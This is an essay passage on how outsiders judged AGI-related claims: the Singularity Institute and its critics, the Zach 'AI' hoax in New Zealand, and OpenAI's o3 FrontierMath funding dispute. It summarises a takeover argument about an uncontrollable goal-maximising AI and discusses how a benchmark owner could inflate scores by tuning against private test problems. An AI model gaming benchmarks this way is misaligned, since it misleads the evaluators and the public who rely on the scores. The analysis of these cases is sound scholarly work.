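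The Human Brain Project did not simulate a human brain, conscious or not, or a complete mouse brain in the detail Markram had wanted. Markram could fairly say that the project changed its goals after 2015, when he was no longer in charge. But he kept Blue Brain, which had separate Swiss funding until it closed at the end of 2024. One of its largest detailed models covered part of a rat's cortex and had 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain.

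## The Singularity Institute, 2010–2016: calls for peer review of an AGI organisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It warned that AGI could be catastrophic and asked for money to make AGI safe. It raised money from private donors, whereas the Human Brain Project got its funding by persuading expert reviewers. By 2011 the institute had published very few peer-reviewed papers.

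Holden Karnofsky, a critic who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the institute's argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). In his summary, a computer vastly more intelligent than people might appear within 20 to 100 years. (This is a much higher bar than matching people at most tasks.) It would probably try to maximise some goal, and people would be unable to stop it. Most possible goals leave out nearly everything people value, so the machine would essentially wipe out humanity unless its designers had taken great care to make its goal "Friendly". Someone therefore had to develop a theory of Friendliness before anyone built the first AGI. The institute hoped to use this theory to build a safe AGI itself, or to give the theory to whoever built the first one.

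In its early years the institute expected to build AGI soon, and before anyone else. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), an essay that openly cherry-picks Yudkowsky's worst forecasts, quotes a 2001 prediction that the institute's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky still expected a small team to find a deep insight and create "a brain in a box in a basement" that would then improve itself. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, and AI has since developed more as Hanson expected.

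The institute was therefore making one claim about a future danger and another about its own competence. Nobody could demonstrate the danger without creating it, and the institute couldn't show that its theory would make an AGI safe until an AGI existed to test it on.

### A donor asks for peer review

In 2010 a member of LessWrong, a discussion website where Yudkowsky published many of his essays, asked why anyone should believe the institute. The member, who was one of its donors, found its reasoning consistent but called it a castle in the air, because it combined many uncertain estimates and no third party had examined them. He asked why people like Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky weren't using all their influence to warn the public if the danger was so great. He wanted the institute to list its premises, the evidence for each and the calculation that led to its probabilities.

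The post drew more than 500 comments. When the member began asking people outside the institute for their opinions, one commenter told him this was "getting bizarre" and that he seemed to be recruiting a "Legion of Doom". He answered that he only wanted some form of peer review.

Most of the institute's defenders gave better answers than this. One pointed out that nobody sane would test the danger by experiment, so people had to reason about it from known science. Another argued that the warning did not depend on a single forecast, because an AI much cleverer than people could do great harm in several ways, including engineered viruses and hacking. Yudkowsky advised donors to multiply the value of each charity's goal by the probability that its claims were true, and give everything to the charity that scored highest. This is sound advice, but to follow it donors would need the probability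 that the member was asking for.

Others told him to do the reading first, which is fair advice for someone who wants to refute an argument. But Yudkowsky's main essays ran to more than a million words, or about 67 hours at an ordinary reading speed, and peer review exists partly so that a few qualified people can do this reading for everyone else. Defenders also said that the institute's conclusions were bound to look odd to newcomers because they were many steps away from ordinary beliefs. This may have been true, but followers of any elaborate and mistaken theory could say the same.

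The institute was also remote from the rest of the AI field. One critic wrote that people who study epidemics have to satisfy peer reviewers and government funders, and that an organisation worried about AI ought to be in close touch with computer scientists. Another accepted most of the institute's argument about danger, but not its apparent belief that AGI was an unsolved mathematical problem that a few people might solve with one insight. This critic thought AGI could easily be a vast engineering task like colonising Mars, and that the institute needed to defend this belief publicly more than any other.

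The member's search turned up one useful outside opinion, from Hanson. According to people who had spoken to him, he put the chance of a small group's AI rapidly taking over the world at about 1%, but the chance of AI of any kind causing an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future) at between 1% and 50%. So a well-informed outsider could reject the institute's favourite scenario and still take the danger seriously.

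### Credentials, code and famous supporters

The institute had already tried to satisfy its critics. Some had said they wouldn't support an organisation that wrote no code, so the institute helped fund OpenCog, Goertzel's project after Webmind. Others had objected that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it made Goertzel, who had a doctorate, its director of research. Someone at the institute, apparently Yudkowsky, complained that "nothing much changes" when it did what critics asked. Only famous supporters had seemed to help, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who gave money, and Kurzweil, who joined the board.

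In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that credentials would not persuade sceptics. He thought people reject a strange idea immediately because it reminds them of science fiction or a doomsday cult, and only afterwards look for a respectable reason. If he got a doctorate, he predicted, they would tell him to come back with tenure at a major university. His example was Eric Drexler, who spent six years working out the technical details of molecular nanotechnology and earned a doctorate for it. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, this did not persuade the people who had told Drexler to get one.

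Hanson replied that there need not be just one true objection. He said that a doctorate, a review by qualified people and the reviewers' verdict can each be relevant, and that the opinions of experts who could build on the work matter much more than the general public's.

Hanson's view explains the institute's experience better. radical_negative_one wrote in *Ben Goertzel* that Goertzel disagreed with the institute's arguments for Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had written in 2005 that if Goertzel's Novamente project ever succeeded, "we all die", and later said that each man considered the other "mostly harmless". Critics who wanted an expert to check the institute's argument had one in Goertzel, who rejected it. OpenCog's code was no more relevant, since it couldn't show whether AGI would be dangerous.

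The institute's famous supporters were weak evidence too. Karnofsky looked for public statements in which Thiel or Kurzweil endorsed its specific views and found none. After watching both men speak at its conference, he suspected that they disagreed with the institute and might support it for other reasons, such as the conference.

### Karnofsky's objections

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend it. He doubted that any theory of Friendliness could be good enough. Even if the institute built an AGI, wrote a formal argument that it was safe, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts have often proved a system secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in their definition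 of "secure". On this view, even excellent peer review could not replace experiments, and the institute's plan allowed for few of them.

Karnofsky also thought that the institute had neglected tools, a safer kind of AI than agents. An agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Nearly all software worked as a tool, and he saw no reason why AGI couldn't. If it could, the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

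Finally, he found the institute's scenario too specific. Narrower AI systems might transform the world before AGI arrived, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent also made it helpful. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

The tool argument has held up only in part. Chatbots were at first close to tools, but companies have since deliberately turned them into agents. Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would choose agents to outrace their rivals. He replied that developers reckless enough to do that would ignore a theory of Friendliness anyway.

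Karnofsky's case against the organisation was stronger. The institute talked of superior rationality but had no prizes, inventions or commercial successes that outsiders could recognise, and it seemed to avoid situations where it might visibly fail. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. He suggested that it seek impressive endorsements and produce some harmless innovation, preferably one that people would pay for. Goertzel had given Marc Geddes similar advice in 2004.

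### Why a tiny chance was not enough

Supporters often said that with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of getting it seems worth the price. If you refuse, the stranger can promise a larger reward.

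The argument also assumes that the donation is more likely to help than to harm. In August 2010, Ian Turner commented on a blog post by GiveWell (2010), asking what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk "ended up bringing about the end of life". To use invented numbers, if a donation had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a two-in-a-million chance of causing one, higher stakes would make the donation worse. Karnofsky believed that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that any effect would probably be harmful.

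Yudkowsky rejected the tiny-chance argument too. He thought people should support the institute only if they believed it was strong and its arguments were good. Karnofsky recommended that donors who cared about these risks but doubted the institute set money aside until a better organisation appeared.

### The institute replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote the review of old AI forecasts mentioned earlier, had become the institute's executive director in November 2011. After reading a draft of the critique, he replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about past incompetence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained.

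Muehlhauser listed changes the institute had made between September 2011 and Karnofsky's critique, so the critique can't have caused them. The institute now had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and a list of open research problems, and several people regularly checked the bank accounts. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined. It had also hired Rachael Briggs, a philosopher with a strong record in decision theory, to write a paper explaining its main theoretical result for a leading philosophy journal.

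Yudkowsky wrote that these improvements would have been impossible without more money. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, pointing out that many of them cost very little and came from a beginner's guide to running a non-profit. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", a damaging admission from an organisation that promoted rationality. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he couldn't run the institute, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either.

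Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in June 2012. He thought people could not reliably check a plan made by something much cleverer than themselves, so merely displaying the plan would not make it safe. This is a better reply than one he had given in 2008, that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky had found the earlier reply vague, since ordinary software produces answers without having goals.

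### Specialists read the papers

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell. MIRI had focused on technical research for three years. Open Philanthropy set up the kind of outside review that the donor had wanted in 2010, and MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered among its best. Four were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. The other was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

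Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research far more closely than a conference examines a paper. It wanted to know whether MIRI was making progress and whether the research would reduce the danger from AI. Seven computer-science professors and one graduate student helped assess progress, while four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, considered both questions. Two of the advisers read each written paper. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection of papers that favoured newer staff, partly to avoid conflicts of interest, because Christiano had worked with MIRI. MIRI wanted to keep one unfinished result confidential, so it presented that result in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered.

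The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, transformed society within 20 years.

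MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its research had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, bad reviews were about equally likely either way, so they were weak evidence about the research. MIRI deserves some credit for saying this before the reviews, when it could not have been an excuse for them. But one paper impressed its outside reviewer, who thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. It was about software for checking proofs, an established field, and had already appeared at a specialist conference. So reviewers could recognise good work by MIRI, at least when it resembled work they knew.

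Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the problem of giving AI the right goals, encourage a greater variety of research, and pay for some of the staff time that the review had taken, rather than reward the papers. It was also unsure of its verdict, because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million a year it had rejected.

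### Who was qualified to judge the danger?

Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI risk by then. In 2012 he had expected the institute's central concern to prove irrelevant. In 2016 he was one of three people at Open Philanthropy whose judgements led to the grant. The three called the risks from advanced AI "an outstanding cause". Conversations with MIRI had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to investigate the subject. In an essay that September, Karnofsky wrote that he had once guessed AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, but had changed his view as he got to know the field.

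A panel of AI researchers in 2010 might therefore have given the donor a misleading answer. Few of them had studied the danger, and Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic writing about it had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive. Rejection by such a panel would have been weak evidence that AI was safe, but much better evidence about the institute's mathematics, which specialists could check, and about its plan to build AGI with a handful of people.

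The donor's more modest request, for a list of premises with the evidence for each, didn't depend on finding the right experts. Readers could have accepted the warning about AI while rejecting the idea that a small team would build it, as Hanson largely did. The list would also have taken little time to write, since Muehlhauser wrote the institute's list of open research problems in 16 hours.

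## Zach, 2017–2020: an AI that did not exist

In 2017 a small charity in Christchurch, New Zealand, announced an AI called Zach, which it said could understand ordinary language and write up medical consultations. Albi Whale, who was 25, had founded the charity, and his father David chaired it. Testers dealt with Zach by email and never saw the machine. Almost everything known about Zach is consistent with a person reading the emails and typing the replies.

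The people who vouched for Zach were experts in medicine rather than AI, though plenty of people were qualified to judge it. The donor who questioned the Singularity Institute in 2010, by contrast, had struggled to find anyone qualified to judge its claims.

### A machine that answered by email

The charity, known as the Terrible Foundation, joined the official Charities Register in July 2014. The journalist David Farrier (2018) reports in *The mystery of Zach the miracle AI, continued* that its phone company was supposed to make large donations to Oxfam, but Oxfam ended the arrangement in 2015 because the donations were too small and came too late.

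Press coverage was more favourable. In January 2017 Stuff, New Zealand's biggest news site, ran a long profile of Albi that mentioned his AI assistant, then called Project Artemis. In August it reported that Zach already ran an international company. Farrier (2026), in *Zach*, calls both articles gushing. NZ Doctor, a trade paper for general practitioners, also published *Introducing the digital assistant that writes better notes than a doctor*.

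The doctor behind that headline was Robert Seddon-Smith, a Christchurch general practitioner. He had sat on a committee about software for medical practices, where a colleague joked that he would like the software to write his notes for him. David Whale overheard the joke and later approached Seddon-Smith. The two became business partners, and Seddon-Smith became a trustee of the charity.

With the patient's consent, Seddon-Smith recorded a consultation and sent it to Zach. At least twenty minutes later, he received notes on what the patient had said, what the doctor had found, what it probably meant and what to do next. He "trained" Zach by emailing back corrections and reference material. In late 2017 John Pickering, an associate professor of medicine at the University of Otago, began teaching Zach to interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

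Seddon-Smith called Zach "a true artificial intelligence" that could apply judgement, although nobody defined AGI. He said Zach was also training as a legal adviser.

Seddon-Smith had also run a trial. *Artificial Artifical Intelligence* (Bartneck, 2020), a podcast by a robotics researcher with a copy of the official inquiry's 900-page file, includes his description of it. Fifteen medical students graded five sets of notes by Zach and twenty by four doctors, in random order, believing that they were auditing the doctors. Zach's notes got better grades than those of all four doctors. Hiding the purpose from the students was good practice, but the trial did not test whether Zach was an AI. A person who can replay the recording and spend 20 minutes on the notes might well beat a busy doctor, so the result was about as likely with a typist as with a machine.

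The trial then appeared in a share prospectus for Omega Health, a company half owned by the charity. Doctors who had shown interest after a talk by Seddon-Smith were invited to invest. The prospectus named Seddon-Smith and David Whale, and listed Pickering and Martin Than, an emergency specialist, as advisers, but it named no technical staff.

### What outsiders could see

On 6 March 2018 Farrier published *The mystery of Zach, New Zealand’s all-too-miraculous medical AI*, in which he asked whether the doctors were emailing a person.

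The slow replies were one reason to think a person was writing them. Seddon-Smith said Zach could deal with only so many queries at once. An executive whom Farrier consulted answered that a real AI would respond almost instantly and that communicating by email was "just silly". This goes too far, since anyone can connect a program to an email account, and an overloaded system can keep its users waiting. The twenty-minute delay is more suspicious because it is roughly how long a person would need to listen to a consultation once and type up the notes. Seddon-Smith said that note-taking took up a quarter to a third of a consultation, and hoped to save three to five minutes, which implies consultations of 12 to 15 minutes.

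Zach also made spelling mistakes. Albi attributed them to an "Enigma layer", software that adapted Zach's replies to the way its correspondent wrote. Honeychurch (2018), in *New Zealand's own Fantastical AI*, objected that people who make spelling mistakes don't prefer to read them, and noticed similar mistakes in Albi's press releases and forum posts. Albi's explanation also doesn't fit a set of notes that Seddon-Smith showed in his talk, which had "adiva" for oedema, the medical word for swelling. A program imitating a doctor should have spelled that correctly. Speech-recognition software might have got the word wrong, but would more likely have produced a real one. "Adiva" looks like a guess by someone who had heard the term but didn't know it.

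The hardware sounded absurd. Seddon-Smith described an overseas supercomputer that weighed several hundred tonnes, used custom chips and was cooled by liquid nitrogen. Its firewall, which screens network traffic, would consist of several Cray XC50 supercomputers. A New Zealand research institute had recently paid $18 million for two of these. In *Zach*, the software engineer Robert O'Callahan (2018) pointed out that the XC50 uses water cooling and that serious AI companies ran racks of cheap servers. A commenter replied that O'Callahan had misread the article, because the Crays were only for the firewall. That hardly makes the description more plausible, since protecting an email address doesn't require supercomputers. Still, a doctor could easily garble a description of a real machine, so the odd details are weaker evidence against Zach than they seem.

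The accounts are harder to excuse. In February 2018 the charity reported $442 million of "equipement", and its equity rose from less than $1 million to $456 million. *RIP Zach* (Farrier, 2020) reports that the charity filed an amended return in the week after Farrier's articles, with $445.5 million less in assets. Honest charities do correct mistakes, but this correction apparently removed a supercomputer from the accounts.

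The remaining signs are common at honest companies. Albi cancelled a 2015 demonstration of Project Artemis at the last minute, according to the organiser. David Whale cited non-disclosure agreements when Farrier asked where Zach was being trialled, and security when he asked who had built it. The AI had previously been called Hannah, Artemis and Titan. David said that a scientific paper was under review, and the Whales promised to publish the code, but neither seems to have appeared.

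The Whales wanted investors and already let doctors use the system, so they had good reason to demonstrate it and little to lose. This makes secrecy a weaker explanation for these signs, although it could account for most of them.

Ian Watson, who studies AI at the University of Auckland, wrote in *Whale hunting* (2018), a post on his blog Universal Machine, that he had found no publications by Albi and that colleagues at large technology companies had never heard of Albi or Zach. His search justified a low prior probability for the claims about Zach, although unknown inventors are sometimes right, as the Wright brothers were.

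O'Callahan's best argument was that a machine able to learn from emails in plain English must already have something like human intelligence. He asked why such a machine would take up doctors' time when it could read Wikipedia, and why its owners would use it to write medical notes in Christchurch. These were good questions in 2018, but language models now learn from huge amounts of internet text and then follow instructions in plain English, and Farrier conceded in a 2026 article that Zach "now essentially exists". O'Callahan was right about Zach, but his assumption that such a machine would be too impressive for clerical work could also have led him to reject a real one.

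### Catching a person at the keyboard

Bartneck compares Zach to a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person controls a robot while volunteers believe it acts on its own. To expose the hidden person, testers need to ask for something a machine could do but one person could not.

Speed is the easiest thing to test. Someone could have sent Zach a 300-page document it had never seen and asked for a summary within two minutes. If the Whales had said Zach was too slow for this, someone could have tested volume instead. At one set of notes every 20 minutes, a machine running around the clock can produce 72 a day, or 504 a week. One typist could not match that, and hiring a team to cover nights and weekends would have been expensive for a charity that spent $325,584 in a year. Actors could have recorded the consultations so that no patients were involved.

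The testers could also have had ten people email Zach at the same moment, since a single typist would have to answer them one after another. A machine with a queue might do the same, so the testers should have made the Whales state in advance how many requests it could handle at once. The easiest test would have been for somebody to sit with Albi and David, with their phones off, while a colleague emailed Zach. A prompt and relevant reply would have ruled out the two most likely typists, though not an accomplice.

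A pass in these tests is much more informative than a failure. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher whom Bartneck interviewed, pointed out that someone could have built a supercomputer to be slow and bad at spelling. But a machine that can do no more than a typist is of little use to a doctor and not worth $442 million. The tests would also be weaker evidence today, because a hidden operator could pass most of them by pasting the questions into a commercial language model.

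Nobody seems to have run any of these tests. Seddon-Smith told investigators that he couldn't think of one that would "absolutely prove" Zach was a machine, and that all he could do was keep using it. A task that a person would fail would have been enough. He was also badly placed to insist on one. He believed Zach was the charity's chief executive and supervised Omega Health, and he recalled that Zach had stopped cooperating until David produced a proper plan. The supposed limit on queries discouraged large tests, and as Zach's trainer, he had a reason to treat every mistake as something for it to learn from.

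Seddon-Smith missed at least one good opportunity to question whether Zach was an AI. When David failed to turn up to a meeting, Seddon-Smith asked Zach where he was. Zach reported phoning David and finding him asleep on the couch. Seddon-Smith conceded to the investigators that a human could have made the call, but thought it was "probably the computer".

### Why the doctors believed

Zach's case reverses the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that a machine that could fool the judge deserved to be called intelligent. The test works only if the judge knows that one of the two is a machine. Seddon-Smith was impressed by Zach's "human level interaction". When Farrier remarked that it was almost like dealing with a human, Seddon-Smith replied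 that it was sometimes hard to believe you weren't. But a human typist is certain to sound human, and hardly any machine did in 2017, so the better the conversation was, the more likely it was that a person was writing.

Seddon-Smith had programmed on and off since he was 11, which may have made matters worse by giving him the confidence to rely on his own impression. He was also a trustee and a business partner, and estimated that he spent a quarter of his time on Zach. Pickering was just as sure. When Farrier suggested that he might be emailing a person, Pickering asked if Farrier was a conspiracy theorist.

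The general excitement about AI probably made the claims about Zach more convincing. McDonald (2018), in *Transfixed by a terrible tall tale*, recalls that the research firm Gartner had placed virtual assistants and machine learning at the "peak of inflated expectations" the year before. Readers had seen so many real advances that one more was easy to believe.

Each person who believed the claims then made them look more credible to the next. Seddon-Smith's enthusiasm led to the story in *NZ Doctor*, which briefly persuaded even Farrier that the trial was "legit". The names of Pickering and Than gave the prospectus some medical authority. The Canterbury District Health Board told Farrier it was interested, although it had not yet met the Whales. When Farrier pressed him, David Whale sent links to the press coverage. He later objected that if Farrier was right, "we have duped many people".

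Nearly all of these endorsements rested on the same fact, that a few medical people had received good emails. Doctors are well qualified to judge whether clinical notes are accurate, but they have no special ability to tell who or what wrote them. Readers who trusted their titles were relying on expertise the doctors didn't have. In the January 2017 profile, before any of the medical endorsements, Albi's co-founder in an earlier AI company had raised the right doubt, saying of the system, "It could have been a person somewhere."

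### The inquiry

New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, which oversees charities, opened an investigation on 13 April 2018. It had told The Spinoff that it was acting because of the media coverage (*Internal Affairs to investigate charity linked to Albi Whale’s so-called AI, ‘Zach’*, 2018). One trustee, Stephen Calvert, had resigned two days after Farrier's first article and wrote to the department that he felt used.

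That August the charity told the investigators that Zach had written some of the emails they had been receiving. Seddon-Smith argued that the machine must be immensely valuable because they hadn't noticed, but they would also have noticed nothing unusual if a person had written the emails. They did notice that Zach's emails resembled Albi's in their wording and spelling mistakes, and were often angry. When they asked Albi where the AI came from, he said, "Mars, technically." When they asked how he could prove that he had one, he said he didn't know and wasn't really that worried.

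David claimed that British accountants had valued Zach at £250 million and promised to send their report the same evening, but it never arrived. Seddon-Smith called the machine "essentially priceless if real" and worthless if fake.

According to the department's report, as quoted by Farrier, the charity gave "inconsistent, misleading and untruthful answers", and nobody could substantiate its claims to be a large multinational with millions in assets. The Whales had also bought the reported AI without the other trustees' approval.

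On 16 December 2019 the Charities Registration Board removed the charity from the register, barred it from registering again for three years, and disqualified Albi and David as charity officers for the same period. The Board's *Statement on the Terrible New Zealand Charitable Trust* (2019) gives the grounds as persistent failures to answer requests for information and to file proper returns, and serious wrongdoing in how the trustees ran the charity. It doesn't mention AI, and the Board could decide whether the trust could remain a charity without deciding what Zach was. The conclusion that Zach was a person therefore rests on the accumulated evidence rather than an official finding, though that evidence seems more than sufficient.

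Nobody went to court or paid a fine, and Farrier found no sign that the Whales had made any money. The charity had defended itself by saying that Albi had "never sought payment for himself". The apparent lack of profit is a reason to doubt that greed was the motive, but it has little bearing on whether the machine existed. Farrier suspects that Albi enjoyed being the only person with such amazing technology.

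### The patients' recordings

Seddon-Smith's patients had agreed to let an AI process their consultations. He told Farrier that they gave consent before and after each recording, and that he never uploaded a recording that contained identifiable information. But a viewer of his talk understood him to say that Zach had access to the patients' electronic records, including laboratory results and psychiatrists' letters. One set of notes was about a woman having a psychiatric episode.

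Removing patients' names protects them less when the listener may be a person in the same city, who could recognise a voice or a story. The patients also had not agreed to let a stranger listen. Farrier asked the University of Otago's ethics committee and the national Health and Disability Ethics Committee about consent, but his article on the inquiry's outcome includes no reply from either. It is apparently still unknown who heard the recordings and whether anyone has deleted them.

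## OpenAI's o3, 2024–2025: a benchmark funded by the company it tested

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Unlike the charity behind Zach, OpenAI had a working system, and it offered test scores instead of testimonials. Two scores drew the most attention. OpenAI reported 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had got beyond 2%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, o3 reached 87.5% in a test run by an outside body. A month later the public learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to most of its problems.

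### The announcement and the talk of AGI

OpenAI presented o3 in a short livestream. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, noted that nobody in the livestream used the term "AGI" except in the name of the benchmark. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reported that people immediately asked whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and that François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI-1, said it had not. Chollet considered o3 a big milestone, but it still failed at some simple tasks. Most people couldn't test o3 themselves, because OpenAI was giving early access only to safety researchers who applied for it.

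Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in January 2025, writing on his blog that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as Time reported, and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. On 20 January, as rumours spread that OpenAI already had AGI, he told his followers to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025), and wrote that the company would not release AGI the next month, "nor have we built it". Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, noted that less than three weeks earlier Altman had published a six-word story: "Near the singularity; unclear which side."

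Altman's statements are consistent, since a company can know how to build something before it has built it. But outsiders could do little to check whether OpenAI knew how, because it had not published a design. It was also losing billions of dollars a year, so it needed investors to believe in its prospects. The scores were some of the best public evidence for Altman's confidence, so it mattered who had paid for the tests.

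### How Epoch made FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has an answer, often a whole number, that a computer can check, so nobody has to read a proof to grade it.

Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models could not be trained on them. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. Ars Technica, a technology news site, reported that this secrecy kept AI companies from training on the problems.

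But OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions and answers. Neither organisation seems to have published what OpenAI paid. One outsider used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that making the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

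Owning the test would help a company even if it never trained a model on the problems. Developers try many small changes while building a model, and those who have the benchmark can run each experimental version on it and keep the changes that raise the score. The finished model may then do better on this benchmark than on equally hard problems from elsewhere. A rival that has to send its finished model to Epoch, and gets back one score, is much less able to select changes this way.

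### What came out, and when

The first four versions of Epoch's preprint did not mention OpenAI. The fifth appeared on 20 December, about seven hours before the livestream. In it, Epoch thanked OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark" but did not say who owned the problems or who could see them.

In January an Epoch contractor with the username Meemi complained on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who had worked on the benchmark had not known about the funding, probably including some of the paper's named authors. On 19 January TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that six contributing mathematicians had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were unsure whether they would have contributed if they had known.

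Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to Meemi. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, and had not named it. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. The company had promised not to train on them, but only verbally.

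Several readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. A contributing mathematician doubted that this would help much, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing. Someone else answered that a company would take a larger legal risk by breaking a written promise. Both points seem right.

Epoch's fuller explanation, published on about 23 January, showed that the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that *an* AI company was sponsoring the work. This weakened part of the apology, because the contract explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI but not why many of the mathematicians heard nothing about a sponsor.

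Epoch also gave confusing accounts of its safeguard, a held-out set of problems for checking OpenAI's results. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then explained that it was finalising a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

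The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this an illusion because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. This is a fair objection to calling the set "held-out", but the set could still expose a simpler kind of cheating. If OpenAI had trained a model on the solutions it had, deliberately or by accident, the model should do noticeably worse on the 50 problems than on the rest.

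### Was the FrontierMath score inflated?

Epoch admitted the undisclosed funding and access. Nobody has established that OpenAI misused that access, and the published evidence suggests that it probably didn't.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AGI, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Fortune asked OpenAI the same question but had not received an answer when Meyer's article appeared. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, did write publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data "at all" to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

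Glazer thought the score was genuine, partly because OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but he said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Romer replied that a technology company can gain from a lie that lasts only long enough to put it ahead of its rivals. Romer's argument is more persuasive, especially for a company that has to keep raising money. The timing is a better argument for the score. According to a commenter on Meemi's post, work on the problems began in about September 2024, which left OpenAI only a few months to use them before it announced o3.

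OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch tested it. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, the results came out on 18 April and were well below what OpenAI had announced, with the released model solving about 10% of the problems. Romer had predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch did so and published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, its sponsor, although it tested a different model from the one in the announcement.

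That difference is one possible cause of the gap. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the model it had shown in December, and an employee said the company had adjusted the new version for speed and everyday use.

OpenAI may also have let the model use more computation per question, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness. OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that roughly matched Epoch's 10%, so a careful reader could already have seen how much the 25% depended on the test conditions.

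Finally, OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch on a different set of 290, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. OpenAI's score of 25.2% is about 45 correct answers. If nearly all of OpenAI's problems were still in Epoch's set, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the others would have scored about 16%. In that case, the different model, the computing or the harness must account for some of the drop, unless the December score was inflated.

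Epoch's retest could not settle whether OpenAI's access to the problems had inflated the announced score. OpenAI had the solutions to roughly 240 of the 290 problems, so a model trained on them would have had an advantage in both OpenAI's test and Epoch's. The most direct check would have been to run the December model on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked, but apparently no outsider did. A later result makes the announced score more believable. About a year after the o3 announcement, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in Epoch's testing, and Google had never had access to the private problems.

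### ARC-AGI-1: an outside tester and a large bill

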